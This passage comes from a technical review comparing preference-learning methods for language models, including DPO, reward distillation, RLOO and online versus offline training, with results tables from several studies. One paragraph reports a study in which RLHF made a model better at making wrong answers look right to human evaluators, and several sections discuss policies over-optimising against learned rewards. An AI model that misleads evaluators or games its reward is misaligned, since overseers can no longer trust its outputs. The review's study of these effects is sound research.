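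In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues labelled dialogues with a simulated judge, which they could also use for evaluation, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They averaged its win rates against the starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset. DPO scored 63.3%, reward distillation 64.6% and preference distillation 68.0%. Iterative DPO reached 72.7% after three rounds of newly generated responses. Zhang and colleagues call their method comparable to iterative DPO, but it scored nearly five points lower.

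Reward distillation was more useful with noisy labels. When the simulated judge's preference was reversed 30% of the time, DPO's average fell to 49.1% and reward distillation's to 55.3%, slightly above iterative DPO's 54.4%. A reward model can average out some random errors before its scores are used to train the policy. At 45% noise, DPO and reward distillation were again nearly equal, at about 38%, and iterative DPO fell to 11.3%. Its preference model was close to useless at that noise level, and each round trained the policy on more of that model's mistakes.

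Few of these studies compare reward regression with a policy gradient at all:

| Study | Squared loss on reward gaps | Other squared loss | Policy-gradient methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, summaries | REBEL | None | PPO, RLOO, REINFORCE |
| Gao and colleagues, chat | REBEL | APA | None |
| Mao and colleagues | Value-based calibration | None | PPO |
| He and colleagues, 2025 | None | Online IPO | PPO, RLOO |
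| He and colleagues, 2026 | None | Online IPO | PPO, RLOO, GRPO |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reward distillation | IPO | None |

(Fisch and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also test squared losses, in experiments with a known judge.)

Only the two 2024 studies directly compare PPO with a loss fitted to reward gaps. In both, the researchers report trying several settings for their own method but not for PPO. A fairer test would give both methods the same starting model, reward model and prompts, tune β, the learning rate and the number of passes equally thoroughly for each, and compare them at equal KL divergence.

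### Running time and memory

Gao and colleagues measured time and peak memory per batch of 512 prompts with 2.8-billion-parameter models, averaging over 100 batches. In their chart, DPO and REINFORCE used the least time and memory. REBEL used about as much as iterative DPO and two-sample RLOO, which also generate two responses per prompt. PPO and four-sample RLOO were slower and needed more memory, PPO because of its value network and RLOO because it generates twice as many responses.

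He and colleagues report times for a 7-billion-parameter policy on two GPUs. An online batch took 14.1 minutes with PPO, 12.9 with GRPO, 12.7 with RLOO and 12.5 with DAR. PPO was about 11% slower than RLOO, while the difference between RLOO and DAR is within the variation between runs. PPO's value network had only 1.5 billion parameters, so one as large as the policy would make PPO slower still.

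Methods that train on a fixed dataset save more time. In Zhang and colleagues' small experiment, DPO took 0.92 hours and reward distillation took 1.54, since it also needs a reward model. Three rounds of iterative DPO took 2.67 hours. A developer who already has a suitable reward model would avoid most of the extra time distillation takes.

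## Experiments where the true judge is known

In most chat and summarisation experiments, one source supplies the preference labels and another, such as GPT-4, judges the trained model. A method may then win because it learned the labelled preferences better, or because its style happens to suit the judge. To rule out the second explanation, researchers can replace the human annotators with a strong reward model that both labels the training data and scores the trained policies. The results then measure how well each algorithm achieved its stated goal.

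### A reward model in place of people

Later experiments followed the design of the 2022 study of over-optimisation by Gao and colleagues (a different group from the designers of REBEL). The study used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as its gold judge. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner. The study then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, these models did barely better than chance.

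The judge is usually much larger than the models that learn from it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully, and a large judge reproduces that difficulty for a smaller reward model.

A known judge also lets researchers compare algorithms directly by their true scores, even when the algorithms move the policy in different ways. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than picking the best of n samples, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how far different algorithms have optimised.

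### What a stand-in judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues distinguish two sources of over-optimisation. The reward model can fail to match the labels, and the labels can fail to match what people want. Their design captures only the first, because it defines quality as the judge's score.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), human evaluators misjudged a model's answers to questions 42.9% of the time before the model was trained with RLHF and 58.5% of the time afterwards. The trained model had become better at making wrong answers look right. This can't happen when the judge is fixed and correct by definition.

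A simulated judge can also be too consistent to reproduce the over-optimisation seen with human labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, compared simulated judges with crowdworkers. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, yet policies trained on its labels showed no over-optimisation, while policies trained on human labels did. The effect reappeared when Dubois and colleagues used 13 different simulated annotators and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. They suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model worse and so easier to exploit.

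With the more varied judges, the ranking of eleven systems in simulation almost matched the ranking with human feedback (a rank correlation of 0.98). This supports using simulation to compare methods, but it doesn't settle the comparison between PPO and DPO, because the two tied at 46.8% in simulation and Dubois and colleagues never trained a DPO model on the human labels.

### NVIDIA's experiment

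Sun and colleagues used this design to compare losses from the RPO family. Their judge was Nemotron-4-340B-RM, a reward model with 340 billion parameters. They fine-tuned Llama-3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each on 100,000 responses from a larger NVIDIA model.

For the preference data, the fine-tuned model wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The judge scored them, and each training pair consisted of the highest-scoring response and another chosen at random. The offline methods trained on this dataset, while the online methods generated new responses and got the judge's score for each.

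The main measure is how often the judge scores a trained policy's response above the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement. Sun and colleagues tested on 1,024 held-out chatbot prompts and the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. They had found MT-Bench too noisy, because its scores fluctuated during a run in which the judge's scores clearly rose.

| Method | Responses per prompt | Chat, 8B | AlpacaEval, 8B | Chat, 70B | AlpacaEval, 70B |
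|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 2 | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Offline SimPO | 2 | 71.6% | 72.0% | 79.6% | 77.0% |
| Offline KTO | 2 | 65.8% | 62.8% | 68.9% | 68.2% |
| Offline KL regression | 2 | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Offline KL regression | 4 | 70.2% | 72.3% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
| Offline squared loss | 2 | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |
| Offline squared loss | 4 | 60.1% | 63.8% | 76.1% | 73.4% |
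| Online KL regression | 4 | 78.6% | 77.9% | 85.7% | 85.5% |
| Online squared loss (RLOO) | 4 | 77.9% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 76.1% |
| Online KL regression, learned reward | 4 | 57.3% | 58.5% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
| Online squared loss (RLOO), learned reward | 4 | 57.3% | 56.7% | 52.6% | 53.8% |

(SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference policy, and KTO learns from labels that mark single responses as good or bad. KL regression is the RPO loss that compares reward gaps as probabilities.)

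The 8B figures are averages of three runs. Each 70B figure comes from one run, so the variation between 70B runs is unknown. With about 1,000 test prompts, each 70B win rate has a standard error of a little over one percentage point from sampling error alone.

### Exact rewards on fixed data

On the fixed dataset with two responses per prompt, the squared loss finished 7 points behind DPO at 8B and almost 10 points behind at 70B. This result is awkward for reward distillation because the squared loss used the judge's exact scores, with no reward-model error, whereas DPO used only which response had won. KL regression also used the exact scores and roughly matched DPO on chat prompts at 8B but trailed it by 3 points at 70B. Using the size of the reward gap therefore gave no clear advantage.

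The way Sun and colleagues built the pairs may have hurt the squared loss. A random response is sometimes nearly as good as the best one and sometimes much worse, so the reward gaps probably vary a lot. The squared loss gives the most weight to the largest gaps, while the KL version limits their influence.

The labels also suited DPO because the judge's choices were always consistent, which left no labelling errors for DPO to fit. In Zhang and colleagues' dialogue experiment, reward distillation clearly outperformed DPO only after they reversed some of the labels.

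A third possibility is that the policy trained with the squared loss stayed closer to the starting model. Sun and colleagues report reward and win rate for the offline methods, but the objective also includes a KL penalty. A policy with a lower win rate can do as well on the full objective if it moved less. They chose β by the reward on validation prompts, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

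Using four responses instead of two made no consistent difference. It raised the squared loss's chat win rate by 4 points at 70B and lowered it by 3 at 8B.

### Fresh samples and the true reward

Online training beat offline training every time when the loss and the number of responses were held fixed. On chat prompts, the gain with KL regression was 8.4 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, and the gain with the squared loss was 17.8 points at 8B and 2.4 at 70B. The gains on AlpacaEval ranged from 2.7 to 11.0 points.

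The online 70B runs did this with fewer prompts. They took at most 250 steps with 64 prompts each, for a total of 16,000 prompts, or 13% of the dataset, while the offline runs used all 120,000. However, the judge scored every new response during online training, which is practical for a reward model but not for a group of people.

### When DPO beat RLOO

At 70B, the offline method DPO beat the on-policy method RLOO. DPO had a win rate of 81.7% on chat prompts, compared with 78.5% for RLOO, and led by 6 points on AlpacaEval. At 8B, RLOO led by 7 points on chat prompts and by 3 on AlpacaEval.

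DPO's lead at 70B almost disappears when measured by average reward, which RLOO directly optimizes. On chat prompts, the judge's average reward was 5.805 for DPO and 5.796 for RLOO, compared with 5.469 for the starting model. On AlpacaEval, the averages were 5.926 for DPO and 5.924 for RLOO. Since DPO improved on the starting model more often, RLOO's improvements must have been larger or its failures smaller.

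RLOO's training was also unstable, and several of its 70B runs crashed partway through, while none of the online KL runs did. The online 70B runs all used the same learning rate, and Sun and colleagues had enough compute to train them on only a fraction of the data. A lower learning rate or more training might have changed the result. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that offline data can be better than fresh samples, especially since online KL regression beat DPO by 4 points on chat prompts and 3 on AlpacaEval.

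### Two losses on fresh samples

Online KL regression beat RLOO by 7.2 points on chat prompts with 70B models. In the runs Sun and colleagues plotted, its reward also rose faster and its KL divergence grew more slowly. They conclude that it optimises the shared objective better. But with 8B models, it led by only 0.7 points on chat prompts and 3.1 on AlpacaEval.

The likely cause is the size of the updates. Suppose one of four responses scores 0.5 higher than the other three, which are equal. At the start of training, RLOO gives the best response an advantage of 0.5, or 5 if its lead is 5. KL regression with the rewards multiplied by 10, which is within the range that Sun and colleagues tried, gives that response a weight of 0.73 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. No response's weight can exceed 1, however large its lead.

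Sun and colleagues compare this to GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO might therefore gain some of the same stability, but they tested neither GRPO nor PPO. Because RLOO and the online squared loss make the same update, the experiment compares two regression losses as much as it compares regression with reinforcement learning. The result supports limiting the influence of large reward gaps, which both regression and reinforcement learning methods can do.

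### Several rounds

Sun and colleagues also repeated KL regression with a 70B model for three rounds, resetting the reference policy after each. In the offline version, the latest policy generated a new dataset at the start of every round.

| Round | Chat, offline | Chat, online | AlpacaEval, offline | AlpacaEval, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
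| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

Online training's lead on chat prompts fell from almost 10 points to zero. Repeating offline DPO in the same way with an 8B model raised its result from 68.0% to 83.0%, compared with 78.6% for the best online method after a single round. Generating a new dataset two or three times therefore gave much of the benefit of sampling at every step.

The later rounds of the offline runs also used new prompts, 100,000 in the second and 50,000 in the third, so some of the gain may come from more varied data. Each reset also let the policy move further from the original model. This can't cause over-optimisation when the true judge is the reward, because its score defines quality, so the steady improvement over three rounds may not carry over to a learned reward.

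### Replacing the true reward with a learned one

In the last two rows of the results table, the online methods had no access to the judge. Sun and colleagues instead trained a reward model of the same size as the policy on the preference dataset, then ran online training against it. At 70B, the win rate on chat prompts fell from 85.7% to 52.9% for KL regression and from 78.5% to 52.6% for RLOO. At 8B, both methods fell to 57.3%. The runs showed reward over-optimisation, with the learned score rising during training while the true score dropped.

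Changing the reward model reduced performance far more than any change to the loss or data. At 70B, it lowered performance by 33 points with KL regression and 26 with RLOO. Switching the online loss from KL regression to RLOO lowered it by 7 points, and switching from fresh samples to fixed data with four responses lowered it by between 2 and 9.

The comparison with DPO also reverses when a developer has only preference labels. DPO learned directly from the labels and reached 81.7% with a 70B model, while online training on a reward model fitted to the same dataset barely improved on the starting model. Sun and colleagues conclude that offline methods can be competitive when only a preference dataset is available.

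But such a complete failure is unusual. In the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, the gold score rose well above its starting value before it fell. In *AlpacaFarm*, PPO with a reward model trained on human labels raised the human win rate against an OpenAI model from 44% to 55%. NVIDIA's learned reward models may have been poor. Sun and colleagues trained each one for a single pass through the data, and say that better training of reward models needs further work. They also used different training objectives for the 8B and 70B reward models, so the two sizes aren't directly comparable.

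A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set may not reveal such a problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges that compare two stories and used them for online DPO. A 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the labels and the final ratings. Some of the smaller judges wrote reasoning before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on existing stories at every size. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating.

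With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained by the verdict-only judge peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the written reasoning may not have caused the difference in ratings. A follow-up with another judge was inconclusive. Raychev and colleagues also warn that their large judge's 79% agreement with Reddit votes on existing stories doesn't establish that its ratings are reliable for stories written by an optimised policy.

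Sun and colleagues used the learned reward only in online training, not on the fixed dataset, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the collapse came from the policy finding new responses that the reward model overrated. Fisch and colleagues did train on fixed data with learned rewards.

### Summaries with a length bias

Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on the human comparisons in the TL;DR summarisation data, treated it as the true judge, and relabelled every pair with it. When one summary was at least 10% longer than the other, this judge preferred the longer one 61% of the time.

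They then selected seven training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% or 80% of the time. Each label still matched the judge's preference, but the selection made longer summaries win more or less often than they would in an unselected sample. A method that learned "shorter is better" from the 20% set would do badly on the final test, because the judge mostly favours longer summaries.

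They compared six methods, all starting from the same small PaLM 2 model:

- DPO and IPO, trained directly on the labels;
- plain reward distillation, using one reward model trained on the same biased set;
- DPO with the pessimistic (forward KL) penalty;
- distillation from one reward model with that penalty;
- distillation from five reward models with the penalty.

They tried seven values of β for each DPO variant and seven values of the corresponding constant for IPO, so they tuned this setting as much for the baselines as for the new methods. They chose settings on validation data and scored the final policies by how much their average reward from the judge exceeded the starting model's.

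Every method improved on the starting model at every level of bias. When the longer summary won half the time or less, all three distillation methods did significantly better than DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models was generally the best. When the longer summary won 70% or 80% of the time, plain distillation did best, again significantly better than both baselines. Fisch and colleagues claim no significant lead at 60%, the level closest to the judge's natural preference. Distillation's advantage therefore appears mainly when the training data misrepresent that preference.

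The pessimistic penalty alone explains little of this. Adding it to DPO brought no benefit over the distillation methods, which suggests that the finite targets mattered more. The penalty did reduce how far the probabilities of both preferred and rejected summaries fell during training.

### Why five reward models helped

The five reward models differed in how much they rewarded length, and Fisch and colleagues recorded which one best matched the policy on each training example. When the training set favoured short summaries, the best match was usually a reward model trained on a subset favouring long ones. The policy could therefore follow a reward model that did not share the bias of the policy's own training set.

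This requires someone to suspect that length is the problem before building subsets that vary in length. Correcting the bias also leaves less data for training. If the longer summary wins in only 6,000 of 30,000 pairs, a subset in which it wins 80% of the time can contain at most 7,500 pairs. Fisch and colleagues also tried combining several checkpoints from the training of a single reward model and saw no gain.

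The error bars cover variation between test examples but not between training runs. In early tests, the results changed little with the random seed, but a full check would have taken too much compute.

### When comparisons overlap

A smaller simulation used three responses with a consistent order, in which the second beats the first and the third beats the second. The data may also include a comparison between the third and the first, which should only strengthen the evidence for that order.

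IPO gives every pair the same target gap, say 1. With only the two neighbouring comparisons, the third response ends up 2 ahead of the first. Adding the direct comparison, whose target is also 1, wrongly shrinks that lead to 1.33. In the simulation, pessimistic DPO's solution hardly changed. Reward distillation avoids IPO's problem in principle, because a reward model's gap between the third and first responses always equals the sum of the two smaller gaps.

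### Helpfulness without an added bias

Fisch and colleagues also tested their methods on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues without adding any bias. The judge was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which hadn't supplied the training labels, so this experiment doesn't follow the known-judge design.

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against the starting model | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Distillation, one reward model, against the starting model | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
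| Distillation, five reward models, against the starting model | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Distillation, one reward model, against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |
| Distillation, five reward models, against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |

Distillation from one reward model won against DPO exactly as often as it lost. With five reward models, its win and loss rates differed by less than 3 points. Fisch and colleagues call the gains modest, and the choice between DPO and distillation evidently made little difference on ordinary data.

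### Why the two studies disagree about the squared loss

DPO did better than the squared loss with exact rewards in the NVIDIA experiment, but worse than the squared loss with imperfect rewards in the experiment with biased summaries. Part of the reason may be how many times each group repeated its training data. Sun and colleagues, who ran the NVIDIA experiment, made one pass. Fisch and colleagues, who used the biased summaries, trained each policy for 10,000 steps of 16 examples, which is more than five passes through 30,000 pairs. Repeated passes should hurt DPO more than the squared loss because DPO has no finite target at which to stop. Both groups chose the best checkpoint on validation data, which would have limited this harm.

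The pairs differed too. NVIDIA's always contained the best of several responses, while the summary pairs came from an existing dataset and had a deliberate bias. The range of β was also wider in the summary experiment, reaching 100, compared with 0.1 for NVIDIA's squared loss. (The reward scales differed, so these values aren't directly comparable.)

Fisch and colleagues did not test an on-policy method, and Sun and colleagues did not test an offline method with a learned reward. So neither experiment shows whether the same imperfect reward model does less harm when a policy fits the model's scores on fixed data or when it trains against the model on fresh samples.

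## Experiments on why fresh samples help

In the NVIDIA experiment, on-policy training beat offline training in every matched comparison with the same judge and loss. On-policy methods usually also differ from DPO in their reward model and loss, and several studies have tried to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of fresh samples.

### Win rates at equal KL divergence

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the squared IPO loss for both online and offline training. They treated an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the true judge and used it to relabel four public datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, Anthropic's harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline runs applied IPO directly to these pairs. The online runs used the same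 pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled fresh responses for IPO. The online runs therefore had no more information about the judge's preferences than the offline runs did.

They plotted each checkpoint's win rate, according to the judge, against its KL divergence from the starting model. On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Online training had a higher peak win rate and generally a higher win rate at the same divergence. The differences were large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two datasets.

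Better tuning of the online runs can't explain their lead, because they all used one configuration, while the offline plots pooled several learning rates, values of β and training lengths. But the policies were small, mostly 770 million parameters, and the test prompts came from the training data.

### Testing coverage, quality, size and loss

Online training might outperform offline training simply because it sees a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair and label from an online run. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline, which changed only when the model saw each pair.

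Training on the shuffled data was little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to online training. Win rates fell only when shuffling changed the order a lot. IPO seems to depend on each response being likely under the policy at about the time the policy learns from it.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the responses in the original datasets were too poor. They built a dataset of response pairs from a fully trained online policy, labeled by the true judge. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting model. A likely reason is that the labels compare two strong responses with each other, but not with what the policy currently writes. If both responses are very unlikely under the starting model, training can reduce the loss by changing the ratio between their tiny probabilities.

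Pairing a response from a partly trained policy with one from a fully trained policy didn't help either. Offline training did better when at least one response came from the starting model. The responses' closeness to the starting model therefore mattered more than their quality or the contrast between them.

The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank only slowly as policies grew to 3 and 11 billion parameters. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank faster on two of three tasks, so the timing of samples may matter less for large models.

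Another experiment tested the role of the loss by replacing IPO with supervised fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better than offline training on two of three tasks. But with this loss, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so coverage could explain the advantage. Fine-tuning directly raises the winner's probability, whereas IPO can widen the gap between winner and loser by lowering both probabilities, as long as the loser's falls more. The winners' probabilities fell in all the IPO runs, most sharply in the offline ones.

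PPO is designed for on-policy samples, so Tang and colleagues didn't test a policy gradient method. Their results show that the loss affects how much fresh samples help, but not how regression compares with reinforcement learning.

### Better at judging, worse at writing

A policy can also be used as a judge by picking whichever response has the higher implicit reward. The offline policies agreed with the true judge on 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs. The online policies did no better than chance, yet they wrote better responses. Even among the offline policies, accuracy on these pairs had little relation to win rate.

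This is less surprising given that online training moves probability towards the better responses among those the policy currently writes, and never requires it to rank the old pairs. None of the policies could rank its own responses significantly better than chance, so all of them were probably far from the optimum.

The separate preference model judged the online run's responses more accurately than either kind of policy did, although its accuracy declined as the policy changed. With IPO, most of the online run's lead disappeared when training used the shuffled data, which had the same labels. Better labels were therefore not enough to explain the lead, and the timing of the responses also mattered.

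### When a model's own responses are worse data

Fresh responses don't always help. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO, either on existing responses from UltraFeedback or on responses the model had just written. One fixed preference model labelled both kinds, so the differences can't come from better labels for fresh responses. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

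| Model | Before training | After training on existing responses | After training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, after a round on existing responses | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Zephyr first gained more from existing responses and then more from its own. According to the paper, this is because a model needs varied responses early in preference training and high-quality responses at a more advanced stage. Phi-2 remained in the early stage. A weak model may rarely write a response worth learning from, and a judge can only choose among the responses it gets.

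### A theorem that predicts no gap

It is unclear why training a policy on a reward model's scores should help if the reward model learns only from the comparisons that DPO uses. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that, under ideal conditions, fitting a reward model and then maximising its score with a KL penalty produces the same policy as DPO. The proof assumes that an ordinary reward model and a policy's implicit reward can represent exactly the same set of reward functions, that the policy network can represent the best policies, and that every optimisation reaches its optimum.

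The proof compares the two routes:

1. The reward model and DPO minimise the same logistic loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward r, apart from constants that don't affect comparisons.
2. The DPO policy has r as its implicit reward, which makes it the optimal policy for r.
3. Reinforcement learning on r therefore ends at the DPO policy.

The theorem doesn't require good coverage or a large dataset. If the data allow several optima, both methods share the same set, although in practice they may reach different ones. The theorem is therefore consistent with the coverage results of Song and colleagues, in which DPO can converge to a bad optimum.

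Swamy and colleagues also argue from information theory that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that labelling fresh responses with it adds none. Any advantage of training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning must therefore come from how well the network extracts the available information from a finite dataset.

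A related theorem concerns SPIN, which treats a human-written answer as the winner and the policy's own answer as the loser. With a linear loss, its average update equals that of supervised fine-tuning, because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own responses. In this case, generating fresh responses without judging them doesn't change the average update.

### Summaries with DPO in every arm

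To test the theorem's prediction, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries, using DPO in both the offline and online arms. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and learned from the same comparisons. In the online arm, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. Both arms used the same learning rate, β and other settings.

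To save compute, the policy generated all the summaries before training on them began. Each "online" run is therefore one round of offline training on the starting policy's responses, so the experiment doesn't test sampling at every step. The two arms differ in the source of the responses, the labeller and how far apart the two responses in a pair are.

Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with GPT-4o as the judge on 600 posts. The lead stayed at 10 to 12 points when Swamy and colleagues varied how much of the preference data both methods used. Without new human labels, a round of online DPO also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, more than a second pass through the original data did.

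They then tested several explanations:

- **More training data.** Adding fresh summaries of other posts, labelled by the reward model, nearly tripled the online dataset but barely changed the win rate.
- **Better regularisation.** DPO's own regularisation was in use in both arms, so a difference in the penalty can't explain the whole gap. They also point out that HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO, still trails full on-policy methods. (*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) nevertheless suggests that offline methods over-optimise because they regularise the policy only on old data.)
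- **A reward model that benefits more from varied data.** They built a narrower dataset from pairs of summaries by the fine-tuned model, with labels from GPT-4o. Online DPO from the fine-tuned model now only matched offline DPO, but a further online round after offline DPO still helped.

The narrower dataset comes closest to separating the effect of the reward model from that of the samples. In the first round, both arms used summaries by the same model, and the reward model's labels were no better for training than GPT-4o's own. Much of online training's lead on the human data may therefore have come from the source of the responses. Alternatively, GPT-4o's labels may be more consistent than people's, which would leave a reward model fewer errors to average out.

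Swamy and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted held-out comparisons. The ordinary reward model did best, an implicit reward without a reference policy came next, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The order was the same when they used each model to pick the best of many summaries. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model (2024)* likewise found that DPO's implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, at sizes from 2 to 7 billion parameters.

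### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation of a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. A reward model only has to score the finished summary, whereas a policy's probabilities for the first word must already reflect the rewards that every possible continuation would earn.

Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. A limited set of comparisons may therefore be enough to find a good, simple reward model. Reinforcement learning then needs to consider only policies that are optimal for simple reward models, while DPO uses the same data to search among all policies. A second theorem in the paper shows that fitting a reward model and then running exact reinforcement learning is equivalent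 to fitting the preference data directly within that smaller set of policies.

They found that reward models much smaller than the policy chose the best of several summaries about as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and that larger reward models were not clearly better. They took this as evidence that summaries are easy to judge.

The hypothesis also predicts that the online lead should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested this in two settings, each time adding a round of online DPO to a policy that had finished offline DPO:

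- **Two-word summaries.** With so few words to choose, a policy hardly needs to plan ahead. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, labelled them and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online DPO improved the win rate by about one point at most.
- **Overlap with a reference summary.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of the human-written summary appear in the response in the same order. A judge has to know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, while a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

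Online training's lead disappeared in both experiments, as predicted, but other explanations also fit the results. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better. A learned reward model may also be poor at predicting overlap with a reference it can't see, and online training against a poor reward model shouldn't help under any of these hypotheses.

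The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited data, but it stayed roughly constant across the dataset sizes tested. Swamy and colleagues argue that full-length summarisation probably needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains, so this result neither supports nor refutes the hypothesis.

### An implicit reward that can judge but not write

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge the idea that implicit rewards rank answers poorly because the policy must also learn to generate them. They prove that an implicit reward can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With β = 1 and a margin of 2, correct answers with a combined probability of one in a billion need to rise only to about one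 in 135 million, so the policy would still almost never write a correct answer even though its implicit reward ranked them all above the incorrect ones.

They tested this by training one-billion-parameter Pythia models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. Yet the policy that defines the implicit reward never generated a correct cycle.

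So a generation-verification gap doesn't always make an implicit reward inaccurate. The broader hypothesis could still be true, because the quality of the policy's own responses is what matters in alignment. A policy that evaluates responses well but generates poor ones also resembles the offline policies of Tang and colleagues.

Razin and colleagues attribute the problem to the implicit reward's reliance on particular tokens. Raising the reward of one response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it, whereas an explicit reward model works from the network's internal representation of the text. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, implicit rewards were less accurate than explicit ones when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but at least as accurate when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

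### When the networks are too limited

The equivalence theorem assumes that the reward model and the policy have matching abilities. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens with unlimited data when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. It measures success by the true reward minus the KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Result |
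|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Two-stage training and DPO are equal |
| Yes | No | Two-stage training is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Equal if both have the same limits; otherwise either can win |

One of their examples shows why a limited policy hurts DPO. Responses D and E have a reward of 1, F has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy network can only produce logits where F's is the average of the other two, so if D's logit rises above F's, E's must fall below F's by the same amount. The comparisons that favour D over F therefore cancel those that favour E over F, and DPO leaves all three probabilities equal.

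With β = 0.1, the best policy this network can represent puts nearly all its probability on either D or E. Its J is about 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the equal probabilities. On-policy training can find this policy because a small random shift towards D lowers the probability of F, and the gradient then increases the shift.

Reward distillation fails here in the same way as DPO, even with exact rewards. If g is the implicit-reward gap between D and F, then the gap between E and F is −g and the gap between D and E is 2g. The total squared loss on the three pairs is (g − 1)² + (−g − 1)² + (2g)², which is lowest at g = 0. Regression on fresh samples follows the gradient of J and can escape, so the difference comes from the samples, not the loss or the reward model.

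However, Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can still fall short when the policy is limited, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its updates closer to the true objective. If the reward model has the same limitation instead, it gives D, E and F equal scores, so reinforcement learning leaves the policy unchanged, while DPO can find the optimum.

The experiments on these cases used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and a dataset of safety preferences. Another model of the same size served as the true reward. Freezing some of a network's layers limited what it could learn. Two-stage training did better than DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were limited, probably because the reward model was too weak. DPO was trained online, so these runs test the role of the reward model, not the value of fresh samples.

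### When comparisons are scarce

A reward may depend on only a few features of a response, while the policy needs many more to account for possible continuations. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the reward for the first token depends on k of d features. With n comparisons, a suitable reward-model estimator has a squared error of order k · log(d)/n, while any estimator of the DPO policy has an error of at least order d/n. If k = 10 and d = 1,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants.

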